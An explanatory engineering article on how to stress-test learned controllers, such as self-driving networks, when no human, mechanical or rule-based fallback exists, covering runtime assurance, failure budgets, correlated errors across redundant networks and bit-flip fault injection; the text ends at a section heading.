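# Stress-testing learned controllers that have no non-learned fallback

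## What changes when a learned controller has no fallback?

A controller is a program or device that reads sensors and sends commands to a machine, such as a thermostat that switches a boiler or an autopilot that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. Most controllers work in a closed loop, in which each command changes the state of the machine, the sensors measure the new state, and the controller uses that measurement to compute its next command. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or simulated trials. Stress testing deliberately exposes such a controller to faults, disturbances and rare situations to find out when it fails.

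Most machines with a learned controller also have a fallback, such as a driver, a mechanical linkage or a conventional program, that can take over when the learned controller errs. A few designs leave out some or all of these. The learned controller's errors then go uncorrected, so testing has to provide the assurance that the fallback used to provide.

### How a controller is learned

The main difference between learned and ordinary software is that data, rather than instructions, determine what a learned program does, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries.

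Engineers train controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert, such as a human driver, and train the network to reproduce the expert's action for each sensor reading. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts it to increase a long-term reward. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the imitation route from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, to PilotNet, which learned from human demonstrations and steered a car on real roads.

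They also describe the known weakness of imitation. Once the network departs from what the expert would have done, it meets situations that are rare in its training data, so it makes further errors, and these compound. Suppose a network steers a car half a degree off the direction of the road. At 25 metres per second, the car moves about 22 centimetres sideways every second. After four seconds it is nearly a metre off centre, where the camera image may be unlike any the human driver recorded. An open-loop test, which replays logged images and compares the network's output with the driver's, would show only the half-degree error, because the car in the log stays in its lane. Seeing the car leave the road would require a closed-loop test, in which the controller's actions change what it senses next.

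The makers of an automated vehicle usually state its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to work. The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly asks aircraft manufacturers, in its safety guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), to cover the full normal envelope in the flight manual, the changes that emergency procedures make to it, and outside conditions such as turbulence and lightning. A learned controller's stated domain can differ from the domain its training data cover. Koopman and Wagner (2016) argue in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data act as the real requirements, and that nobody can easily tell whether they are complete. If a moderately rare case is missing, the network may respond to it in a way that no engineer expected.

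### What can take over

The oldest fallback is a person, but regulators give credit for it only under certain conditions. The FAA's guidance asks manufacturers to verify that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly and in time, without exceptional skill or strength. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades a hazard partly by its controllability, meaning how well a driver could avert the harm. Koopman and Wagner ask how that grade applies to a fully autonomous car, where a passenger may be asleep and it is unclear how much credit a designer can take for an emergency stop button.

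A mechanical linkage, such as a steering column, carries a person's force to the wheels when the electronics fail, so it only helps if someone is there to steer.

A rule-based program can take over without human intervention. The Boeing 777 has such a fallback, though neither of its controllers is learned. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a complex normal controller written for the 777 and a secondary controller based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The 777 should fly under its normal controller only in states where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

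The last kind is shutdown, in which a simple device cuts the drive or applies the brakes. Koopman and Wagner report that APD, an unmanned vehicle, had a monitor that shut it down when it went too fast.

### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a monitor can take control away from an untrusted controller while the machine is running. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, traces to a paper Sha published in 2001.

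Sha explains the principle with a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program is allowed to reorder the list but not to change its items. A small check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

Control is harder, because often no check can tell whether a command is the right one. What a monitor can check is whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying the command out. The loop runs as follows:

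1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the state to which the command could lead.
3. If the verified backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command passes unaltered.
4. If not, the monitor switches control to the backup.
5. Control returns to the learned controller when the danger is over, or, in a "latched" design, only after a separate release condition holds, such as a reset by an operator.

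Everything depends on the switching condition in the third and fourth steps. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate it with a car driving towards a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. They therefore separate the states that break no rule from the smaller set of states from which the car can still stop. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest possible braking, the car is recoverable as long as

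v² ≤ 2ad.

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, d must be at least 25 metres. The switch has to come earlier because the monitor checks only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the length of the time step. If the step is a tenth of a second and the learned controller might wrongly accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during it, the limit for this car rises from 25 metres to almost 28.

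The safety proof requires no knowledge of how the learned controller works. Engineers must show that the backup, started anywhere in the recoverable set, keeps the system there, and that the switch to the backup happens in time. Sha also requires an implementation in which faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on schedule and works under every fault the designers have assumed. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex and need not be repeated when that controller changes. They still want some confidence in the main controller.

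In the best-documented of the reported rescues, a human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turning F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a dive. Auto GCAS, a rule-based system that predicts collisions with the ground, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A monitor can miss a danger, or it can raise a false alarm and intervene needlessly. The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms so seriously that they ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

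The same architecture is now used for learned controllers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests a controller trained by imitation on a mobile robot, with certified controllers as its fallback. The robot stayed safe when faults were deliberately introduced. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement that the backup be verified in advance and relies on checks during operation instead. Even the backup can then be a neural network, with the checks as the remaining non-learned part.

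*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that neither good architecture nor testing nor verification before deployment can alone guarantee that a learning-enabled machine will encounter only the behaviours its designers foresaw. A design without a fallback lacks the layer meant to handle unforeseen behaviours.

### When stopping is safe and when it is not

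How much the lack of a fallback matters depends on whether the machine can safely stop after a fault. A fail-safe system can reach a safe state by stopping or shutting down, but a fail-operational system has to keep working because stopping at once is dangerous.

Hobbs and colleagues sort vehicles in nearly this way when they choose backups. Ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest somewhere safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup flies it in a safe circle, which requires a working controller throughout. A spacecraft's backup puts it in a safe orbit.

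Cars fall in between. Cutting the power in the middle lane of a motorway is not safe, so a car needs a few more seconds of control to reach the roadside or stop in its lane. Koopman and Wagner call this a "safing mission". If the stopping computer breaks down at random once in 1,000 hours, the chance of a breakdown during a ten-second stop is about three in a million. This calculation covers only random breakdowns. A short stop doesn't help if the road scene that made it necessary also triggers a flaw in the stopping program.

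In aviation, the FAA uses "fail-safe" differently, for designs that assume any single part may fail during a flight and that survive the failure, often with backups that keep the function going. An airliner that is fail-safe in the FAA's sense is largely fail-operational in the sense used here.

### Degrees of having no fallback

Few machines have no fallback at all. Taking out the steering wheel and pedals, as in Tesla's Cybercab, removes the person in the car and the mechanical linkage as fallbacks, but the software may still contain rule-based checks. Engineers use "end-to-end" for driving in which one trained model maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands, but Guan and colleagues point out that many systems sold or published under that label keep structured intermediate steps and safety filters.

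The table sets out some possible arrangements, from the most protected to the least.

| Arrangement | What can still take over | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving with an attentive driver at the wheel | The driver | The driver notices too late |
| No manual controls; a rule-based program checks each trajectory and can brake | The rule-based program | Bad data from sensors that both use |
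| No manual controls; a separate device can only cut the drive | Shutdown | A place where stopping is dangerous |
| No manual controls; the driving network also plans the emergency stop | Nothing independent | Any misreading of the scene |
| Fixed-wing drone flown by one network, with no remote pilot | Nothing, and it cannot stop | Any serious error |

The fourth row is the easiest to misjudge, because a car that can pull over by itself appears to have a fallback. The same network plans the stop, so pulling over gives no protection against the network's own mistakes. If the network has failed to recognise a lorry on the hard shoulder, its plan may steer the car into the lorry. Pulling over is useful when a tyre bursts or a camera reports a fault, since the network may still read the road correctly. Running a second copy of the network on another computer protects against a broken chip, but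 both copies would misread the lorry.

### The failure budget

The value of an independent fallback is easiest to see in numbers. Let λ be the rate at which the learned controller makes an error that would cause an accident if nothing corrected it, and m the probability that the monitor and backup together fail to correct such an error. The accident rate is λ × m. If the controller errs once in 10⁴ hours, and the monitor and backup miss one error in 10⁵, then

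10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

Engineers can hope to measure both figures. Ten thousand hours is about fourteen months of continuous running, and they can estimate m by provoking errors in simulation instead of waiting for them. Without the monitor and backup, the learned controller must itself improve a hundred-thousandfold, to 10⁻⁹ errors per hour, or about one error every 114,000 years.

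The multiplication holds only if the two parts fail independently. Strictly, m has to be the monitor's chance of a miss when the learned controller errs, and those may be the hard cases, with low sun or spray on the lens. Suppose that one error in 1,000 has a cause, such as a dirty sensor, that also disables the monitor, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The accident rate is now about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher, and a better monitor that relies on the same sensor would barely change it. Under the FAA's guidance, failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

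A backup can also break without anyone noticing, since it does nothing most of the time. The FAA's guidance includes a worked example for such hidden failures. If the chance that the hidden failure is already present is 1 in 1,000, the other part may fail no more than about once in 10⁶ hours, which again gives a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

False alarms also add to the accident rate, and they are the best argument for doing without a fallback. If a monitor brakes a car needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 ends in a serious collision, false alarms cause 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, 100 times the 10⁻⁹ from missed errors. That is still far below the 10⁻⁴ of the unprotected controller, so the argument is strong only when the learned controller is already very good.

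### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

The target is older than any learned controller in an aircraft, and its derivation is rough. According to the historical appendix of the FAA's guidance, British regulators certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of them together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions related to its systems, and divided the allowance equally, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it still considers service experience with them acceptable.

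The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to one failure condition among a hundred. A single network that flew the whole aircraft would combine many of those conditions, so it could arguably be allowed a larger share. That share could not exceed the total for all hundred conditions, 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still a thousand times stricter than one error in 10⁴ hours. There is no reason to apply the aircraft figure to cars, for which Koopman and Wagner use the record of New York taxi drivers as a benchmark.

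Two further rules in the FAA's guidance make a low calculated failure rate a poor reason to remove a backup. First, no single failure may be catastrophic, almost regardless of how improbable it is. If a wrong command from the network counts as a single failure, a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ would not normally be enough for certification. Second, the figures apply only to hazards that statistics can describe. The guidance classes mistakes in requirements or design as "errors", not failures, and addresses them through disciplined development and checking. A network's misreading of a scene looks more like a design error than a part wearing out, because it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. The budget above therefore only illustrates how much a fallback contributes to safety. Whether λ is stable for a learned controller is a separate question.

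### What a test now has to show

When a learned controller has a verified backup, the most important tests check whether the monitor switches to the backup in time and whether the backup then recovers the machine. The learned controller may fail some of its own tests without endangering anybody. Without a backup, tests must show that the learned controller itself responds in time and recovers the machine, and they need repeating after every retraining.

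A learned controller with no fallback has to behave correctly throughout its operational design domain. Avoiding collisions in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that it does. The car approaching the wall must start braking before the 25-metre limit every time, because nothing else will keep it out of states from which it cannot recover.

A learned controller with no fallback also has to recover from its own errors. Testers need to start it off-centre, too fast or halfway into a skid, and let it drive until it has either regained control or failed. Good scores on recorded driving are weak evidence that it can recover, because competent human drivers seldom get into such states.

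A learned controller with no fallback also has to keep working in a degraded condition, such as when a camera is blinded, a message is late or a memory cell is corrupted. How much control it must keep depends on the machine. A car needs enough to reach a safe stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft needs enough to land. Koopman and Wagner argue for bringing in a separate system at this point because you "can't trust a sick system to act properly".

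A monitor is still useful for testing a controller that has no fallback. Koopman and Wagner note that defining a monitor's safety envelope also provides the pass/fail criterion for tests. A manufacturer that leaves the monitor out of the vehicle can still run it in the laboratory to record every moment when a backup would have had to step in.

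## How do learned failures differ from component faults?

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 distinguishes two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure can occur unpredictably at any time in a hardware element's life, and it follows a probability distribution. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar. *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, uses another ISO document's wording, which states that a systematic failure occurs with probability 1 once certain conditions hold.

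A trained network fails systematically. Engineers normally freeze it before it enters service, and Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a frozen network always gives the same response to the same input, whether the response is right or wrong. Randomness enters mostly during training, through the starting weights and the sample of data, and is over before the controller enters service. Systematic failure is therefore compatible with Delseny and colleagues' description of machine learning as fundamentally stochastic.

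### A worn bearing and a trained network

A broken bearing in a car's steering motor is a component fault, while a network misreading the lane markings when the road is wet and the sun is low is a learned failure.

| | Worn bearing | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accumulated load, heat and dirt | A particular kind of scene |
| Timing | Unpredictable for one bearing, fairly predictable for ten thousand | Whenever such a scene occurs, from the first day of service |
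| Independence between copies | Two bearings seldom fail in the same minute | Every copy fails on the same scene |
| Detectability | Noise, heat, or disagreement with a healthy twin | The output looks normal and a twin agrees with it |
| Repair | A new bearing of the same design | New data and retraining, or a narrower operational design domain |
| Effect of an update | Replacement restores the old failure rate | Behaviour can change in any scene, so the old record may no longer apply |

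Learned failures can be harder to detect than component faults, which matters most when there is no fallback. Engineers catch many hardware faults by comparing the outputs of two units running side by side. But a network that misreads the road still produces a smooth, plausible trajectory, and a second copy produces the same one, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Repair differs too. A mechanic who replaces a bearing can still use the failure statistics for that type of bearing. But retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in every scene, so a fix for wet roads may change how the car behaves at a dry junction. Manufacturers also send the same update to every vehicle, which is why a recall for a driving fault can cover a whole robotaxi fleet.

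Mechanical parts can also have systematic faults, such as a batch of bearings packed with the wrong grease, and a learned controller can also fail randomly, because it runs on chips that suffer faults such as a flipped bit in memory. The network adds a large number of systematic faults that nobody wrote or has listed.

### What redundancy is worth

The standard defence against random failure is a second channel. Suppose that each of two channels fails with probability p = 10⁻⁵ on a given occasion, and that the machine is lost only if both fail. If they fail independently, the probability is

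10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

ISO 26262 uses the term "dependent failures" for cases where this multiplication gives the wrong answer, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. One kind is the common-cause failure. Engineers often allow for it by assuming that a share β of each channel's failures also disables the other channel, which gives

joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.1, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is less than 10⁻¹⁰. The pair therefore fails about once in a million occasions, which is ten thousand times more often than if the channels failed independently and only ten times less often than a single channel. Making both channels ten times more reliable cuts the independent term a hundredfold but the common-cause term only tenfold.

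For misreadings by two copies of one network that receive the same input, β is 1, and the joint figure stays at 10⁻⁵.

Designers might then try building the second channel separately, with a different team, different data or a different type of network. Software engineers have long asked whether this restores the 10⁻¹⁰. They call the approach N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer.

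### Joint failure without any contact

The common-cause share suggests an identifiable shared cause, such as a power supply. In a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, Eckhardt and Lee gave a model in which programs fail together even though their developers have only the problem in common. The model requires only that some inputs are harder than others.

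Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x if a randomly chosen team wrote it. The result takes four steps:

1. Inputs arrive in service with certain frequencies. Averaged over them, one program fails with probability p = E[θ].
2. The two teams work without contact. On any particular input x, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure probability is E[θ²].
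4. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The probability that two such programs both fail on an input equals the square of the mean difficulty plus the variance of difficulty. Because variance cannot be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

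Variance in difficulty across scenarios can dominate the probability that two versions fail together. Suppose the mean failure probability is 10⁻⁴. If every scenario is equally difficult, two versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁸. If the failures all lie in one scenario in 10,000, where every version is certain to fail, the joint probability is 10⁻⁴ and the second version adds no protection. In an intermediate case, 1% of scenarios are hard and 1% of versions fail in each of them. The mean is still 10⁻⁴, but the joint probability is 10⁻⁶. Measuring only the average failure rate of single versions would not distinguish these cases.

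Voting can make errors more likely on some inputs. If a fraction θ of teams would produce a version that gets a given input wrong, the majority of three versions is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 0.9, the majority is wrong 97% of the time, compared with 90% for one version picked at random.

Using different methods for the two versions could in principle avoid this problem. If one version has difficulty θ_A and the other θ_B, the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance. This covariance can be zero, or negative if cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. A camera and a radar might come close to this in fog, but two camera networks probably would not.

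### Programs written separately

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, without talking to each other, wrote their own versions of a program that read a set of radar points, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 tests, each version ran on a million random inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would allow, and later work by the same group traced most of the joint failures to a few types of mistake in the geometry.

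Advocates of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent, which is a narrower question than whether several versions are worth having.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents in 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the tool did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same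 inputs.

One mistake accounted for much of this. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points, so these programs reported that the points did not fit when they did. Agents from different companies made the same mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict for a hard part of a problem.

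Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three, and the average number of failures per million fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the gain expected under independence voting delivers. Three independent programs that each failed 387 times in a million would produce a wrong majority less than once in a million, so voting delivered roughly two-thirds of the expected reduction. But for a machine without a fallback, the remaining failures matter most, and there were about 300 times as many as independence predicts.

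The gain also came from eliminating one very bad program, which had failed more than 10,000 times. At the 95th percentile, a group of three failed 419 times, barely fewer than the 429 failures of a single program. On the hard inputs, the groups contained too many programs with the same mistake.

### Networks trained separately

All of these were conventional programs, written by people or by learned models. A training run, rather than a programming team, produces a neural network. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) measured how much the errors of networks from two runs coincide. They trained pairs of small image classifiers, some pairs on handwritten letters and others on photographs of animals and vehicles, and varied whether the two networks in a pair shared training data, architecture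 and weight initialization method.

The measure is the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For letters, it was 0.71 when the networks shared everything, and a different architecture or different initial weights barely changed it. Using separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters, and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. In the most diverse pairs of letter classifiers, each network got roughly 10% of the letters wrong. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 1.1% of letters, but a correlation of 0.58 implies that both are wrong on 6.5%.

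For two channels with the same small failure probability p, Gottschalk and colleagues derive

joint failure ≈ ρp + p².

This formula is Eckhardt and Lee's result with the variance of difficulty written as a correlation. With p = 10⁻⁵ and ρ = 0.1, it gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the same as a common-cause share of 10%. With ρ = 0.58, the second network does not even halve the failure probability. The 0.58 figure comes from toy networks with error rates of 10% or more, so it is not a forecast for a car, and correlations may be different among very rare errors. Reaching the full 10⁻¹⁰ would require a correlation about as small as p itself, and demonstrating such a small correlation takes roughly as much test data as demonstrating the system's failure rate directly.

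The researchers also tried two ways to make the networks independent. Penalising one network during training for favouring the other's wrong answers could push the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit, a crude stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still fell well short of independence.

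Another of their results is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a network's own confidence as a warning. When they sorted the images by how unsure the two networks were, the correlation dropped to around 0.25 where both were least sure and was close to 1 where both were most confident. If one network was wrong on an image in the most confident group, the other nearly always was too. Some of these images may be mislabelled, which would make the networks look worse than they are.

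Commercial systems show the same pattern. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on eleven datasets, three systems at a time. On one set of spoken commands, the three error rates were 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%. All three systems failed on about one recording in 500, whereas independent systems with those error rates would all fail on about one in 100,000. The gap was proportionally smaller where the individual systems were less accurate. On a set of facial expressions, all three erred on 6.6% of the images, compared with the 1.6% expected if their errors were independent.

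Toups and colleagues followed the systems from 2020 to 2022 and found that updates seldom fixed the shared failures. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 303 of its errors on a set of customer reviews, but none were on reviews that both competitors had also got wrong. Across all updates that improved a system, cases where the other systems also failed made up 27% of the errors but only about 10% of the corrections. An engineer who relies on two suppliers' networks may therefore see both improve every year while the rate at which they fail together hardly changes.

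Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces that every system misread. Difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense depends on how the systems are built, so testers cannot find the hard scenarios just by asking which ones would trouble a human driver.

None of these classifiers controls a machine, and it is much less clear how often the errors of separately trained driving networks coincide. But this evidence gives little support for multiplying the networks' failure probabilities.

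### Looking again at the same scene

A controller can also get redundancy by observing the same thing repeatedly. A car approaching a stop sign takes many images of it and needs to recognise the sign in only some of them. Suppose the network misses a sign in one image out of ten, and the car fails to stop only if the network misses it in five images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of failing to stop is 0.1⁵ = 10⁻⁵. If the misses are all caused by stickers on signs, a sticker that causes one miss is there in all five images, and the probability is 0.1.

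Pai works through a more realistic case, an emergency braking system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The fallback is intact here because the crew look out for the signs themselves, and the system's warning is an additional layer. The network examines 12 images in succession, and a simple rule confirms a sign if the network detects one in at least 6 of them. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations.

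To turn that target into a requirement on the network, Pai assumes that misses are independent and equally likely in every image. The system fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. With a 0.1 chance of a miss per image, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The system would reach that limit at about 0.124 per image, so Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that detects the sign in only 90% of images thus seems to give a system that works 99.99% of the time.

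The assumption that misses are independent is false, as Pai acknowledges. The images show one scene a fraction of a second apart, and the network has no memory and always treats the same image the same way. In the worst case, it misses a sign in every image of the sequence. If all its misses were like this, a network that met the required miss rate of 0.1 per image would fail to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the rate the safety target allows. If only 1% of signs were invisible to the network and its other misses were independent, the system would still fail on at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the allowed rate.

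Pai argues that the independence assumption is used only to write the requirements. Verification has to use real, correlated image sequences and check the target for the whole system as well as the figure for single images. That is a fair answer as long as somebody does check the whole-system target. The danger is that someone will instead measure the hit rate on unrelated photographs, find it above 90%, and calculate the whole-system figure with the binomial formula. This shortcut would be worse for a controller without a fallback than for this system, because no pilot would be looking at the sign.

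### Can software have a failure rate?

Some engineers object to assigning failure rates to software at all. Software doesn't wear out, and any departure from its specification was there from the start, so a figure such as "10⁻⁵ failures per hour" seems to make no sense. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and doesn't help uncover the design flaws that cause systematic ones. She considers hardware techniques even less suitable for machine learning. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines likewise set no failure probabilities, but require more rigorous development when a failure would be more serious.

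The usual reply is that the fault is deterministic but the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. Pai writes the network's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of meeting, in service, each input on which the network gives a wrong response.

Suppose a driving network always misreads a white trailer standing across the road against a bright sky. In a city centre, the car meets that scene once in 20,000 hours, so the failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The operator then moves the car to a port, where the scene occurs once in 500 hours, and the rate rises to 2 × 10⁻³ per hour. The network is unchanged, but its failure rate is forty times higher because the rate depends on the surroundings as well as the network.

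A component's failure rate depends partly on its conditions. A bearing, for example, fails sooner in heat and dust. *Systematic Failures and Probability* (Schäbe, 2025) starts from a textbook definition of reliability that includes the phrase "under given conditions". For hardware, these conditions include temperature, humidity and vibration. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) argues that a learned system's training data also define part of its environment, so an object missing from the data lies outside the intended conditions. No instrument as simple as a thermometer can measure how far a street scene lies from the training data.

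The reply therefore succeeds, but it provides less than reliability engineers are used to. Hardware analysis tools commonly assume a constant failure rate, as the one described in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* does. If the rate is constant and units fail independently, a fleet's failures are spread out over time. A thousand cars with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour have one failure every ten hours on average. If a rare combination of low sun and a wet road instead triggers the failures, and it affects the whole city for one hour in 10,000, the average is the same. But the fleet then goes about a year without a failure and has a thousand in one hour, so test drives on most days would find no failures.

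Khlaaf's point about design flaws also still holds. From a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁴, an engineer can't tell whether the network fails in one recognisable scene, which retraining might fix, or in a thousand unrelated ones. To find out, the engineer has to search for the failures themselves.

Engineers seem to be moving towards using failure rates with these limits attached. Pai puts the network's failure probability into a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to calculate how component failures combine into a system failure, and calls this a departure from convention. He notes that European aviation regulators have proposed linking safety targets to the measured performance of learned components. He adds that the probability is constant only while the mix of inputs stays the same, a condition hardware engineers seldom have to state so plainly. The figure therefore needs a defined operational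 design domain and a stated period for which it holds.

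## What do hardware faults do to a learned controller?

A learned controller runs on ordinary chips, and chips fail at random. Radiation or a low supply voltage can change a single stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an error called a bit flip. A bit flip can make a network send a wrong command in a scene it has always handled correctly. Engineers studied these failures long before anyone put a neural network in a car, so the methods of hardware reliability should carry over best to this kind of fault. The main experimental method is fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a fault to observe its effect on the system.

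### How an injection experiment works

The experimenter first chooses a fault model, such as one flipped bit, two flipped bits or a bit stuck at 1, and then chooses where the fault occurs. A flip can hit a weight (one of the trained numbers that define the network), an activation (an intermediate result computed from the current camera image) or a register (where the processor holds the values it is working on). Timing also matters, because a wrong steering command may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous beside a lorry.

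The experimenter also decides whether the fault occurs once or repeats, usually based on its location. A wrong activation or register value normally disappears when the processor computes the next frame, a fraction of a second later. Weights stay in memory for the whole journey, so a flipped one distorts every frame until the computer reloads the network.

The experimenter then compares the journey with and without the fault. Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Kayotee*, tested driving software from the chip maker Nvidia in this way. A closed-loop simulation rarely runs exactly the same way twice, so they compared each faulty run with the range of values from fault-free runs. They sorted the outcomes into these classes:

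- Masked: every monitored value stays within its normal range.
- Detected but uncorrectable: the program crashes or hangs.
- Silent data corruption: a value in the software is wrong, and the program carries on.
- Actuation error: the corruption reaches the steering, throttle or brake command.
- Safety breach: the car can no longer stop before the point of collision, or it moves more than half a metre from the centre of its lane.

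A controller crash is one of the milder outcomes of a hardware fault when the car has a fallback, because the missing commands can trigger the fallback. If the car has no fallback, nothing controls it after the controller crashes at speed.

### What one flipped bit does

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

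(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

A weight of 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 3 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero |
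| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit raises the stored exponent by 128 to 254, which makes the weight 2¹²⁷. Any sum that includes this weight is then likely to be meaningless. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only 6 × 10⁻⁸, too little to have a noticeable effect.

Engineers often save memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers with a shared scale factor. If the scale is 0.01, the integer 50 represents a weight of 0.5. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 0.51. Flipping the sign bit changes the integer to −78 in two's complement, which makes the weight −0.78. The integer always stays between −128 and 127, so no flip in it can produce an extremely large weight.

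*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares how bit flips affect two number formats in a network that controls a robot arm. With 16-bit floating-point weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single large weight changed the robot's action by 38% of its normal size, and ten or more random flips produced outputs that were not numbers. With 8-bit integers, 300 random flips barely changed the action. Engineers usually choose a number format for speed and cost, but the choice also affects how well a controller withstands radiation.

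### From random injection to guided search

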